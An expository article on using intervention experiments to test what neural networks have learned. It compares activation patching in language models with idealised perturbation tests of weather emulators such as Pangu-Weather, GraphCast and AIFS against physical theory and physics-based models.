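# Intervention experiments as evidence of learned causal structure in weather and language models

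## What an intervention can show about a trained model

An intervention experiment changes one thing in a neural network's input or internal numbers and measures the effect on the output. Researchers run these experiments to find out which dependencies the network learned in training. Two groups use them heavily. Meteorologists mostly change the input of weather emulators, neural networks that forecast the atmosphere, and compare the response with the one expected from physics. People who study language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly change the internal numbers.

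A network can predict well from correlations that have little to do with how the system works, so accuracy alone doesn't show that it has learned the system's causal structure. For example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the network design behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting stars under Newton's laws. On solar systems outside the training set, its predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained the same network a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None was Newton's law, in which force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance, and some didn't include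 distance at all. For a comparison model that started from the true masses, positions and velocities, the search returned the correct law every time.

Transformers can avoid this failure. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of it to the earlier team's division of each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which left the network to learn which bins were neighbours. With continuous coordinates and some noise in the training sequences, their transformer fitted ellipses to the orbits. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, they found that its internal numbers represented Newtonian forces. A transformer can therefore predict orbits by continuing a curve or by computing a force, and a prediction score is a poor way to tell which it is doing.

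### Weather emulators and language models

A physics-based forecast model solves the equations of fluid motion numerically. Developers of an emulator leave the equations out. They train a network to turn the state of the atmosphere at one moment into the state some 6 to 24 hours later, usually on about 40 years of ERA5, a reanalysis: a reconstruction of past weather that combines a physics-based model with observations. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, write the scheme as

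$$x(t + \Delta t) = NN_\theta(x(t)),$$

where $x$ is the state and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers that training sets. For a longer forecast, one feeds the output back in as the next input, over and over. This is a rollout.

Training of this kind rewards only low prediction error. Hassanzadeh and colleagues illustrated this by reversing the training pairs, so that the network had to predict yesterday from today. On ERA5, the backward network stayed skilful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for its forward counterpart. A physics-based model cannot do this, because the atmosphere dissipates energy, and when the equations run backward, dissipation changes sign and tiny errors grow rapidly. The backward network has therefore not learned the equations of motion in reverse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its skill to the training data, which omit small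 and fast motions.

A language model similarly reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one, but no one has equations for which token should follow.

Both kinds of network work in layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called activations, from those the previous layer produced. GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather emulator, takes two atmospheric states six hours apart and passes them through 16 layers. At each layer, it holds 512 numbers for each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026). A language model holds a list like this for each token instead of each point.

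Researchers can read all of a network's activations, and they usually do so with a probe, a small classifier trained to recover some quantity from the activations, such as whether a word is plural. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

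### Observing a value and setting it

To show that a model uses the information present in it, one has to change something in the model. On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward developed and Millière and Buckner apply to language models, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while everything else stays fixed.

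The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer to distinguish observing from intervening. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms, so low readings help forecast storms, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make storms more likely. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm after *seeing* the reading $x$ as $P(Y \mid X = x)$, and the probability after *setting* the reading to $x$ as $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$. In Pearl's formalism, every variable has an equation that computes it from its direct causes. Setting a variable means replacing its equation with a constant, leaving the other equations unchanged, and recomputing the variables that depend on it.

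Woodward adds conditions for a clean intervention on X. The intervention alone must set the value of X. It must affect Y only through X. Giving a patient a pill violates this condition if the act of giving it helps recovery but the drug does nothing. Nothing else that influences Y may prompt the intervention, and the intervention must not change Y's other causes.

Neural networks suit this framework unusually well. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as three of Pearl's equations,

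$$H_1 = f_1(X), \quad H_2 = f_2(H_1), \quad Y = f_3(H_2),$$

with input $X$, activations $H_1$ and $H_2$, and output $Y$. Zeroing one number in $H_2$, or copying it in from another run, replaces the computation of that number and touches nothing else. There is no randomness inside, so for a given input the outcome is fully determined. No meteorologist can do that to the sky.

The condition about routes around X is hard to verify, because an experimenter can overwrite a set of activations exactly and still not know whether they carry only the quantity of interest. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) also documents that common techniques often push activations to values unlike any that the network normally produces. This is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates pathways that are otherwise inactive.

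### Three claims

Suppose a network predicts storms from station data that include a barometer reading. Lower the reading in the input, leave the rest alone, and the predicted chance of a storm goes up. The experiment has established a fact about the network, namely that its output depends on the needle. As a statement about weather it would be false. Discussions of what a model "has learned" tend to run together three claims:

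1. The model's output depends on X.
2. A particular component inside the model carries X, and the output depends on it.
3. The dependence in the model matches the dependence in the world.

An intervention on the input establishes that the output depends on X, at least for the inputs that the experimenter tried.

A claim about what a component does needs an intervention inside the model. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) consider a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations, refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test. Neither result shows that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or guarantees the same effect on a new method of getting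 around refusals. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to models that generate video. Its test was to push the activations along a direction found by a probe and count how often a ball that would have rolled left rolled right.

"Directly" is therefore a fair word for what an intervention does for claims 1 and 2, with the proviso that showing a component *matters* is easier than showing it carries X and not some companion of X. A probe and an intervention together make a decent case. For the match with the world they make almost none, and a little algebra shows why. The Stanford entry sets out two systems. In both, $Y = aX + U$, where $U$ is noise. In one of them Y acts on Z:

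$$Z = bX + cY + V.$$

In the other it does not:

$$Z = dX + W, \quad \text{with } d = b + ac \text{ and } W = cU + V.$$

The two systems produce identical correlations among X, Y and Z. If $V$ is noise unrelated to the rest, the best prediction of Z from X and Y is $bX + cY$ in both systems, and a network trained on enough data will find it. Raising Y by one unit in the network's input then raises its output by $c$. This is the correct effect in the system where Y acts on Z, but in the other system the correct effect is zero. More data of the same kind will never correct the mistake, and neither will examining the inside of the network, because it does the same thing in both cases.

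Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, found an internal feature of the weather model GraphCast that is active at the same points of the computational mesh whatever the weather. Removing it raised the error of two-day forecasts of a standard pressure-height field by 19%, so the forecast depends on this feature even though it corresponds to no recognised atmospheric quantity.

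### With and without a reference response

The claim about the world requires a reference response, which is the response the intervention should produce. The researcher must know this response independently of the model under test. It might come from theory and observation, from a physics-based model given the same disturbance, or from the rules of a game.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) show in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* that a network can forecast a physical system well while getting some of its dependencies wrong. They trained four networks to imitate a simulated fluid that convects between a warm plate and a cold one. Using the simulation's equations, they computed how a later temperature depended on every point of the starting state, then compared that pattern with the one in each network. All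 four networks forecast well, with average relative errors below about 0.12 even after 100 steps. Agreement with the reference pattern, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, averaged about 0.8 for the best network and about 0.3 for the two worst, one of which was the second most accurate forecaster. A side result is the most relevant to language models. Each network's computed dependencies closely predicted its own responses to small disturbances, even where those dependencies were wrong, so passing this kind of self-consistency test doesn't show that a model has learned the real system's dependencies.

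There are then two separate choices in any such experiment: where to intervene, and whether a reference response exists.

| | With a reference response | Without a reference response |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the input** | Disturbed weather input: add a small low-pressure system and compare with what theory and observation lead one to expect | Edited prompt: change a detail in a story and watch how the continuation shifts |
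| **Change internal activations** | Edited emulator feature: strengthen a cyclone feature and check the forecast against physical balances (a partial reference) | Patched language model: copy an activation from one prompt's run into another's and watch the answer |

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested the emulator Pangu-Weather by disturbing its weather input in ways whose outcomes meteorologists already knew.

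In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of the weather model GraphCast as a few active components, or features, from a large dictionary. One feature was active around tropical cyclones, and when they scaled it up during a forecast of Hurricane Ida, the predicted storm grew stronger. There is no correct value for the size of that increase, because the atmosphere contains no such feature to scale. They could still check whether the altered forecast obeyed constraints that hold approximately in any real storm, such as the balance between wind speed and the pressure gradient around the eye. For moderate changes, it largely did. This check can rule out impossible responses, but it can't identify the correct one.

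Interventions on game-playing models can be checked against the rules of the game. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) changed the colour of one disc in a network's internal representation of an Othello board, and the rules then determined which moves the network should treat as legal.

The edited prompt doesn't fit its cell in the table exactly, because some edits have a right answer. Millière and Buckner discuss stories that test whether a reader can track a character's false belief. In 2023 one researcher found that GPT-3 performed as well as nine-year-old children on the classic versions, and another found that small conceptual changes to the stories made performance much worse. Any adult can say where the character in an altered story will look for the lost object, so a model's response to those edits can be checked against a one-word reference answer.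 For most edits to most prompts, though, nobody can say how the next-token probabilities should change.

In a patching experiment, the experimenter knows what answer to expect, but that expectation comes from the model's own output rather than an independent reference. In Millière and Buckner's illustration, a model completes "The capital of Germany is" while one of its components receives the activation it had for the same sentence about France. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries something about the country. "Paris" is the target because the model gave that answer on the France prompt. Researchers often score such tests by a logit difference, the model's raw score for one answer minus its score for a competitor. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, imagine a patch that changes this difference by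 0.5, and point out that single patches cannot in general show whether the component would still contribute 0.5 after a change elsewhere in the network. There is also no reference outside the model that establishes 0.5 as the correct amount.

Comparisons between the two fields usually set physics tests applied from outside to weather emulators against interventions inside language models. These experiments differ on both axes of the table: where the intervention is made and what reference the results are judged against. Most of the difference in evidence comes from the reference, but the comparison makes it seem to come from the place of the intervention. GraphCast also has internal features, and a language model's prompt is an external input, just as a pressure field is. Moving a language-model intervention from the prompt to the activations gives better evidence about where in the network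 something happens, but not about whether what happens there is right.

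## Idealised disturbances in weather emulators

Hakim and Masanam were the first to run the classic experiments of dynamical meteorology on a weather emulator. They used Pangu-Weather, a transformer from Huawei Cloud trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017. It forecasts wind, temperature, humidity and the heights of 13 pressure surfaces on a quarter-degree grid, using four separately trained networks with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Hakim and Masanam used four disturbances to test whether it had learned how air moves or only which weather patterns tend to follow others.

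### Holding the average atmosphere still

A small disturbance is hard to follow in real weather, which changes everywhere at once. Hakim and Masanam therefore added their disturbances to a seasonal average of the atmosphere, $\bar{x}$. An average doesn't stay put either, because the network turns it into something slightly different at the first step. They measured this one-step drift,

$$d\bar{x} = N(\bar{x}) - \bar{x},$$

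and subtracted it at every step of the forecast:

$$x(t+1) = N(x(t)) - d\bar{x} + f.$$

Here $N$ is the network, $x$ is the state of the atmosphere, and $f$ is an optional push added to the output at each step. Without a push or a disturbance, $x(t)$ equals the average atmosphere $\bar{x}$, and the right-hand side becomes $N(\bar{x}) - N(\bar{x}) + \bar{x} = \bar{x}$, so the state never changes. Any change that follows a disturbance is therefore due to the disturbance, apart from rounding errors.

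The average is smoother than any single state in the training data, so the method gives the network an input unlike those it was trained on. Developers of physics-based models often start instead from an artificial steady state defined by a formula, which is even further from the training data. Participants tried such a state on Nvidia's emulator FourCastNet at a 2025 summer school on testing atmospheric models, the Dynamical Core Model Intercomparison Project (DCMIP). *Insights from the 2025 Dynamical Core Model Intercomparison Project (DCMIP-2025)* (Jablonowski, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the steady state broke down right away and that the school switched to Hakim and Masanam's approach.

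Each disturbance was local, fading to zero at a chosen distance from its centre. In the atmosphere, the effects of a local disturbance travel outward at finite speed. For small waves, meteorologists can calculate this speed, the group velocity, from theory and so work out where the response should not have arrived yet. Pangu-Weather's training does not enforce this limit. In historical weather, many distant places vary together, and a network that relied on those correlations would predict an instant change over Canada in response to a change over Japan. Hakim and Masanam initially hypothesised that local disturbances would immediately produce a global response.

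A local disturbance is also efficient. As Hakim (2025) points out in *Dynamical Tests For Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Models*, it contains waves of many lengths, so a single run tests all scales at once.

### Steady tropical heating

In the first experiment, Hakim and Masanam warmed the air over the tropical western Pacific and its surroundings by 0.1 K per day, from the surface up to the 200 hPa level, on an average December-to-February background. This is the only one of the four experiments that uses $f$.

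Matsuno and Gill developed the theory of the tropical response. Steady heating at the equator sets off a Kelvin wave, which travels east along the equator and leaves winds blowing back toward the heating. It also sets off Rossby waves, which are large, slow waves that exist because the effect of the Earth's rotation changes with latitude. These leave a pair of cyclonic gyres, one on each side of the equator, toward the western end of the heating. A train of alternating highs and lows should also extend into the middle latitudes, more strongly in the winter hemisphere.

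Pangu-Weather produced both the tropical pattern and the wave trains. After 5 days, the 500 hPa height (the altitude where the pressure is 500 hPa, roughly 5.5 km) had risen slightly over the heated region and fallen north of it. By day 20, the largest anomalies exceeded 100 m. The wave train was larger in the Northern Hemisphere, where it was winter.

The response has the right shape, but its size is difficult to judge because winter jet streams are unstable. A disturbance that reaches them can keep growing by drawing energy from the jet, so the 100 m at day 20 may owe as much to this growth as to the heating. A model can also get the pattern right but its strength wrong. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (2026) found that AI climate models driven by observed sea-surface temperatures reproduced a Matsuno-Gill type of pattern in the trends for 1981 to 2014 but collectively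 underestimated its magnitude.

### A trough over the North Pacific

The second disturbance was a trough, an area of low 500 hPa height, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track. Hakim and Masanam built it by computing how every other variable tends to vary with the height at 40°N, 150°E over many winters. This produced a typical trough with its winds and temperatures, and they cut the trough off at 2,000 km.

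A trough like this usually precedes a surface cyclone, and it should also spread into a packet of waves whose leading edge moves faster than any individual trough. The emulator produced both effects. By day 2 a surface cyclone had formed east of the upper trough, as expected. By day 4 the cyclone and trough were almost vertically aligned, as they are in a mature storm, and the wave packet had reached western North America. Small cyclones with warm cores also appeared upstream, resembling the polar lows that form over the North Pacific in winter when cold air crosses warmer water. With a summer background, the cyclones were much weaker and no polar lows formed.

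This result is meteorologically rich, but it is a fairly easy test of learned physics. The disturbance was built from ERA5 statistics, and ERA5 contains many North Pacific troughs followed by cyclones. A network that had learned only what usually follows such a trough would also do well.

### A low without wind

The third experiment removes that advantage. Hakim and Masanam kept the trough's height anomaly at 500 hPa and set all its other anomalies, at every level, to zero. Outside the deep tropics, wind normally blows along the height contours in geostrophic balance, in which the Coriolis force, the sideways deflection due to the Earth's rotation, balances the pressure force toward the low. A deep low with no wind around it is badly out of balance, and ERA5 contains nothing like it.

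Physics prescribes what should follow. Air accelerates toward the low, the Coriolis force turns it to the right (in the Northern Hemisphere), the low partly fills, and wind and height settle into a new balance. The rotation sets the pace, through the Coriolis parameter. At 40°N it is

$$f_c = 2\Omega \sin 40^\circ = 2 \times 7.29\times10^{-5} \times 0.643 \approx 9.37\times10^{-5}\ \mathrm{s^{-1}},$$

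where $\Omega$ is the Earth's rate of rotation. The inertial period, the time in which freely moving air would complete one circle, is $2\pi/f_c$, about 67,000 seconds or 18.6 hours. A quarter of it is 4.7 hours. Pangu-Weather came close to balance in about 6.

That comparison is encouraging but loose, and one can do a little better. Suppose the pressure force per unit mass stays constant at $a$, and the air starts from rest. Its speed toward the low, $u$, and its speed along the contours, $v$, are then

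$$u = \frac{a}{f_c}\sin(f_c t), \qquad v = \frac{a}{f_c}\left(1 - \cos(f_c t)\right).$$

After a quarter of an inertial period, $v$ first reaches its balanced value $a/f_c$, but $u$ is just as large then, so the wind still crosses the contours at 45°. By time $t$ the wind has turned through an angle of $f_c t/2$, so it becomes parallel to the contours only after half a period, 9.3 hours. Hakim and Masanam's reference time was a quarter turn of a Foucault pendulum at 40°N, about 9 hours. The two times are equivalent because the pendulum also turns at the rate $f_c/2$.

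| Time | Lowest height anomaly | Wind in Pangu-Weather | Turn according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −100 m | None | – |
| 1 hour | −89 m | About 5 m/s, into the low | 10° |
| 3 hours | −74 m | About 10 m/s, still inward, turned clockwise | 29° |
| 6 hours | −58 m | Nearly parallel to the contours | 58° |

So the wind turned in the right direction and over a matter of hours, though somewhat faster than the formula predicts. Letting the force weaken as the low fills raises the last figure only to about 63°. The remaining difference may not be an error of the network, because the formula leaves out the jet stream and everything above and below 500 hPa. Running a physics-based model with the same low would show whether it is.

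How the wind adjusts towards balance matters more here than the fact that it ends up balanced. *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2026) compared forecasts from three other emulators with ERA5 data smoothed to the same effective resolution, and found a very similar degree of geostrophic balance. A network that makes realistic weather maps will therefore make balanced ones, and *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) found that some emulators clean up even random noise in their input. A network that replaced a strange low with an ordinary one would also end in balance, but the wind would not obviously blow straight into the low first and then veer. However, the three maps presumably come from three networks, the 1-, 3- and 6-hour versions, each applied once. If so, no single network produced the whole adjustment.

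Hakim and Masanam also moved the low to the equator, where the Coriolis parameter is zero. The air flowed directly toward the centre. It turned more slowly than at 40°N, and in opposite directions on either side of the equator, as it should. Signals spread along the equator at around 20 m/s, a typical speed for tropical gravity waves (waves driven by buoyancy). The experiment is a good check because the same disturbance has to produce a different response at a different latitude.

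Hakim later noted that the response in the equatorial run looked too localised and lacked long waves, and that the forecast jumped every 3 hours, with the largest jump at 24 hours. The jumps arise when the forecast switches from one of the four networks to another. Emulators more generally seem to handle gravity waves poorly. In *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models* (2024), a local disturbance produced no gravity waves in GraphCast.

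### Hurricane seeds

Atlantic hurricanes grow from weak low-pressure systems, but only if these are strong enough to develop while still in favourable surroundings. Hakim and Masanam placed lows of varying strength in Pangu-Weather at 15°N, 40°W, on an average July-to-September background. Lows with a pressure anomaly of less than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. The stronger lows moved northwest around the subtropical high, as real storms do, and those that started stronger took a more northward track. Theory also predicts this difference in track and attributes it to a circulation that a storm creates around itself, which Pangu-Weather can barely resolve.

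Hurricanes draw their energy from the heat released when water vapour condenses. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero, a seed disturbance that had previously intensified quickly decayed. Pangu-Weather does not compute condensation, and they describe what it has learned as a "conditional association" between water vapour and storm development. They are right to be cautious, because a completely dry atmosphere is far outside anything in ERA5, and the hurricane would also decay in a network whose forecast simply deteriorated on such an input. Drying only the air around the storm would be a more informative test, as would checking whether a winter cyclone, which depends less on moisture, survives in a completely dry atmosphere.

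### How severe the tests were

Hakim and Masanam predicted that the emulator would fail by producing a global response, but none of the four experiments showed one. This is stronger evidence than if they had predicted success. However, the evidence consists of contour maps. In the trough experiment, the height contours are 20 m apart and the first map after the start is for day 2, so a faint worldwide response at the first step would not be visible. The heating experiment is a stricter test, with contours every 0.3 m on day 5.

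Agreement was also a matter of judgement. Hakim and Masanam describe it as "qualitative, if not quantitative", and they call the choice of experiments subjective and the exercise a plausibility study. They ran no physics-based model on the same disturbances, so the reference response was a textbook pattern with a direction and a rough time scale. In most of these experiments, a network could be wrong by a factor of two and still pass. In 2025 Hakim still listed direct comparisons with physics models as needed, "but harder", partly because such models are difficult to start from an unbalanced state.

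The network's design might also keep disturbances local without any learning. Pangu-Weather first groups grid points into patches, and in each layer a patch exchanges information only with others in the same window. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025), which adapted the architecture to a simpler climate model, gives the original window as 6 by 12 patches horizontally. Stacking layers lets a disturbance spread further, but it still has to pass from window to window. Hakim and Masanam state that no constraint prevented a global response, which is true of the training but less clearly true of the architecture.

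A network's architecture can limit its ability to simulate transport. *Learning to Advect* (2026) trained convolutional networks, in which each layer combines only neighbouring grid points, to move a blob of tracer around a sphere. The networks succeeded until the distance exceeded the combined reach of their layers, then failed catastrophically.

*Forecast Error Diagnostics in Neural Weather Models* (Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, 2025) describes ConvCastNet, a convolutional emulator with a 3-degree grid and a 12-hour step. When its developers disturbed the 500 hPa height field, the response stayed in the Northern Hemisphere for the first six days (Perkan and Zaplotnik, *Global deep-learning weather prediction model evaluation and error diagnostics*). The network has nine blocks of four convolutional layers. If each layer reaches one grid point in every direction, the 36 layers reach 36 points,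 or 108° of latitude, in a single step, and the coarser grids in the middle of the network extend this further. The disturbance could therefore have crossed the equator within 12 hours, so a hard limit in the architecture cannot explain why it took more than six days. The architecture might still explain the delay through a soft limit, since even a network with random weights usually responds most strongly near the point of disturbance.

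The obvious control is to run the same experiment on an untrained copy of the network, but none of the studies of disturbed weather emulators described here reports doing so. *Interpretable Compound Flood Forecasting with Evidence-Graded Explanations* (2026) compared trained flood-forecasting networks with untrained copies of the same design, some with physical structure built in. In the Miami area, the untrained physics-based copies already attributed about as much of the flooding at tidal gauges to storm surge as the trained ones did. On simulated data, the ranking of rainfall effects appeared only after training. The study used just one random initialisation per design, but the same caution applies to weather emulators. An untrained Pangu-Weather would surely not grow a hurricane or turn the wind clockwise, but it might well keep a disturbance local, which was the result that surprised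 Hakim and Masanam most.

Sometimes the network needs locality to respond correctly, so locality is not always an unearned advantage. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, studied ACE, an emulator trained on simulations from a physics-based climate model. They were interested in nearly uniform global heating of about 0.1 K per day, comparable to the effect of greatly increased carbon dioxide.

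Rainfall should then decrease, because the heat released by condensation roughly balances the cooling of the atmosphere by radiation. Warming the whole column of air by 0.1 K per day takes about 12 watts per square metre. If heating from condensation has to fall by the same amount, global rainfall drops by about 0.4 mm a day, out of roughly 3.

The standard version of ACE, which combines information from the whole globe to predict rainfall, failed an idealised test whose answer Mahesh and colleagues had estimated from first principles. They then restricted the rainfall calculation to the column of air above each place and its immediate neighbours, and this version, trained on the same data, passed. They suspect that the standard version failed because the training data contain large local temperature changes but no globally uniform ones. Two networks can evidently learn the same data and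 still respond differently to an intervention absent from it.

### Repeats on other emulators

Later groups have repeated the experiments on several emulators, with mixed results. The broadest of these studies is *Results from Idealized Testing of Machine Learning Atmosphere Models* (2026), a master's thesis from Indiana University. All the models tested appeared to move toward geostrophic balance when given an upper-level low without its winds. In the tests of wave growth, most models produced at least one physically unrealistic feature. The thesis's ratings of the responses range from "qualitatively correct" to "physically implausible", depending on the test.

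At the 2025 summer school, participants ran the North Pacific trough experiment for 25 days in Pangu-Weather and in SFNO, Nvidia's successor to FourCastNet. According to the school's results page, *ml group*, the wave developed in both models, but it was weaker in Pangu-Weather than in SFNO, and somewhat weaker than in the original study. The participants used a 6-hour step throughout, whereas Hakim and Masanam had used the longest step available, which may partly explain the weaker wave. Disturbances also grew where the participants had not introduced any. In SFNO they formed a ring of four to six waves in the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. GraphCast behaved very differently on a GPU and on a CPU, possibly because the two handle numerical precision differently. The participants called all these results preliminary, but they cast doubt on the late stages of such runs, because if tiny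 numerical differences can grow on the supposedly steady background, then not everything on a map for day 20 is a response to the experimenter's disturbance.

Limon's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *The Intersection of AI and Climate Modeling*, compared two versions of GraphCast in the trough and tropical heating experiments. The version with 37 vertical levels produced the expected waves substantially better than the one with 13. The method is awkward to use with GraphCast because the experimenter has to decide how to apply the disturbance to its two input states. The 37-level version also requires the past six hours of rainfall as input. Limon set this to zero and left open whether that was appropriate. The average must also be taken at the same hour of every day, because the networks' inputs normally follow a daily cycle.

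Zhu and An (2026), in *How Initial Perturbations Affect AI-Driven Tropical Cyclone Predictions?*, also tested tropical cyclones in Pangu-Weather. They placed storms on seasonal-average backgrounds in the Atlantic and the northwestern Pacific, then varied their intensity and position. They conclude that the network mostly follows the dynamics. But changing the initial intensity by 1 to 3 hPa made little difference to later forecasts in the Atlantic, whereas the difference would have grown in a typical physics-based model. The same change did affect forecasts in the northwestern Pacific. Moving the storm by 50 km produced unexpected responses in both basins. Hakim and Masanam had interpreted their 5 hPa threshold as a sign of realistic physics. Zhu and An's Atlantic result raises the possibility that the network is instead too insensitive to small changes there.

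The developers of ConvCastNet chose a disturbance for which theory predicts opposite outcomes. A Rossby wave in a westerly wind of speed $U$ moves east at

$$c = U - \frac{\beta}{k^2},$$

where $k$ is $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength and $\beta$ is the rate at which the Coriolis parameter increases northward (the formula ignores the wave's north–south structure). Long waves have a small $k$, so the second term wins and they move west. At 45°N in a wind of 15 m/s, the changeover comes at a wavelength of about 6,000 km. Perkan, Zaplotnik and Skok, in *ConvCastNet*, report that a wide disturbance of the height field did initially move west, and a narrow one east. A network that merely carried every anomaly along with the wind would get the wide one wrong. The eastward response travelled faster than $c$, which need not be a fault, since the energy of Rossby waves can travel downstream faster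 than their crests.

### Swell without wind, winter without ice

The most extreme inputs so far come from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS*, Hahner, Zampieri and colleagues (2026) extended the centre's emulator to ocean waves and sea ice and tested it on physically unrealistic states.

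In one experiment, Hahner and colleagues calmed the whole ocean except for a few isolated patches of long swell, with periods of 25 to 30 seconds. The training data contain no swell without wind-driven waves. The swell nevertheless travelled coherently across the ocean basins, and the wind raised new waves elsewhere that matched those in an undisturbed forecast. In deep water, the energy of a wave with period $T$ travels at $gT/4\pi$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. For 25 seconds this is about 20 m/s, or 1,700 km a day. The researchers judged the result from maps, so comparing the swell's speed with this value would be an easy way to make the test stricter. They also found that, with the waves gone, the emulator put the Antarctic ice edge too far north. The version used here has no sea-ice input and had inferred the ice edge from the waves.

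In the other experiment, they deleted all sea ice from the initial state and, to remove traces of it, warmed the water it had covered by up to 2 K. The ice came back gradually over the next two months, starting in the winter hemisphere, which was the Arctic after a February start and the Antarctic after an August start. Its area recovered faster than its volume. Growth was quick at first and then slowed, as it does in nature, where thicker ice insulates the water below.

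Hahner and colleagues conclude that the emulator responds to the large-scale conditions for freezing. The seasonal pattern alone would not establish this, because a network that drifted back toward the usual ice cover for the time of year would also show it. The slowing growth is harder to explain this way, though not impossible, since any steady relaxation toward a normal value also starts fast and slows down. One could separate the two explanations by removing the ice and keeping the air there too warm for freezing. A network that drifted back toward the usual ice cover would still grow the ice back.

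## The same disturbance in an emulator and a physics-based model

Hakim and Masanam judged their emulator against textbook patterns. A paired experiment uses a second model instead: the experimenter gives the same disturbance to an emulator and to a physics-based model, and compares how the effects grow. Each system runs twice, once from an undisturbed state $x_0$ and once with a small disturbance $\delta$ added. For an emulator $N$, the effect after $t$ steps is

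$$D_N(t) = N^t(x_0 + \delta) - N^t(x_0),$$

where $N^t$ means applying the network $t$ times. The same subtraction for the physics-based model gives $D_M(t)$, the reference response. Much of each system's own bias cancels, because the effect is a difference between two runs of that system. The experimenter can also use real weather instead of holding the atmosphere still, since both runs share the same changing background.

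Selz and Craig ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), using disturbances far smaller than any error in a real forecast.

### The butterfly effect in three stages

In any chaotic system, small differences grow. Meteorologists often use "butterfly effect" for something stronger: the smaller the initial difference, the faster it grows, so forecasts have a limit that better observations cannot remove. Suppose instead that differences of every size grew at the same rate $\lambda$. A difference of initial size $\epsilon$ would then reach a size $E$, at which the forecast is useless, after a time

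$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{E}{\epsilon}.$$

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to argue that errors at small scales spread to larger ones so quickly that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks. If differences instead doubled every day, each tenfold cut in the initial error would add 3.3 days to the forecast, with no limit on how far ahead it could reach.

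Later simulations filled in the physical process, which has three stages:

1. Differences grow extremely fast in convection, the rising air of thunderstorms and heavy rain. Within 6 to 12 hours, the clouds in the two runs no longer resemble each other.
2. Gravity waves and the air flowing out of the storms carry the differences outward. The Earth's rotation then brings them towards geostrophic balance.
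3. The balanced differences grow with the large weather systems, until even planetary-scale patterns differ.

Ordinary forecasts start at the third stage because their initial errors are already large. The first two stages matter only once the initial error falls to about 10% of its current size. An emulator could therefore forecast very well without having learned those two stages, and only an artificially small disturbance would reveal that it hadn't.

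### Six AI models and one reference

In a 2023 pilot study, Selz and Craig tried the idea on Pangu-Weather alone. Tiny disturbances grew much too slowly, which would imply that better observations could extend forecasts indefinitely. In 2026 they added five more AI models: Microsoft's much larger Aurora, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and GenCast, version 2 of Nvidia's FourCastNet (which uses the SFNO design), and NeuralGCM. NeuralGCM is a hybrid that solves the equations for large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes, such as convection.

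The forecasts began on 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. ECMWF, the European forecasting centre, estimates the uncertainty in its initial states by varying the observations and the model. Selz and Craig took five samples of this uncertainty, shrank them to 0.1% of their size, and ran each model from the five resulting states for three days. They measured the spread of the runs by the difference kinetic energy,

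$$DKE = \mathrm{var}(u) + \mathrm{var}(v),$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the eastward and northward winds at 300 hPa, and the variance is across the five runs. GenCast normally draws fresh random numbers for each forecast, so they fixed the random seed to leave the disturbance as the only source of spread.

The reference was ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, with grid spacings of 2.5, 20, 40 and 80 km. ICON simulates large convective clouds directly at 2.5 km and uses an approximate scheme for them at the coarser spacings. The coarse versions are a useful control for smoothness, because emulators produce maps with less detail than their grids could show, and ICON at 80 km is about as smooth as most emulators. They still showed the butterfly effect, so smoothness alone doesn't explain why an emulator fails to show it.

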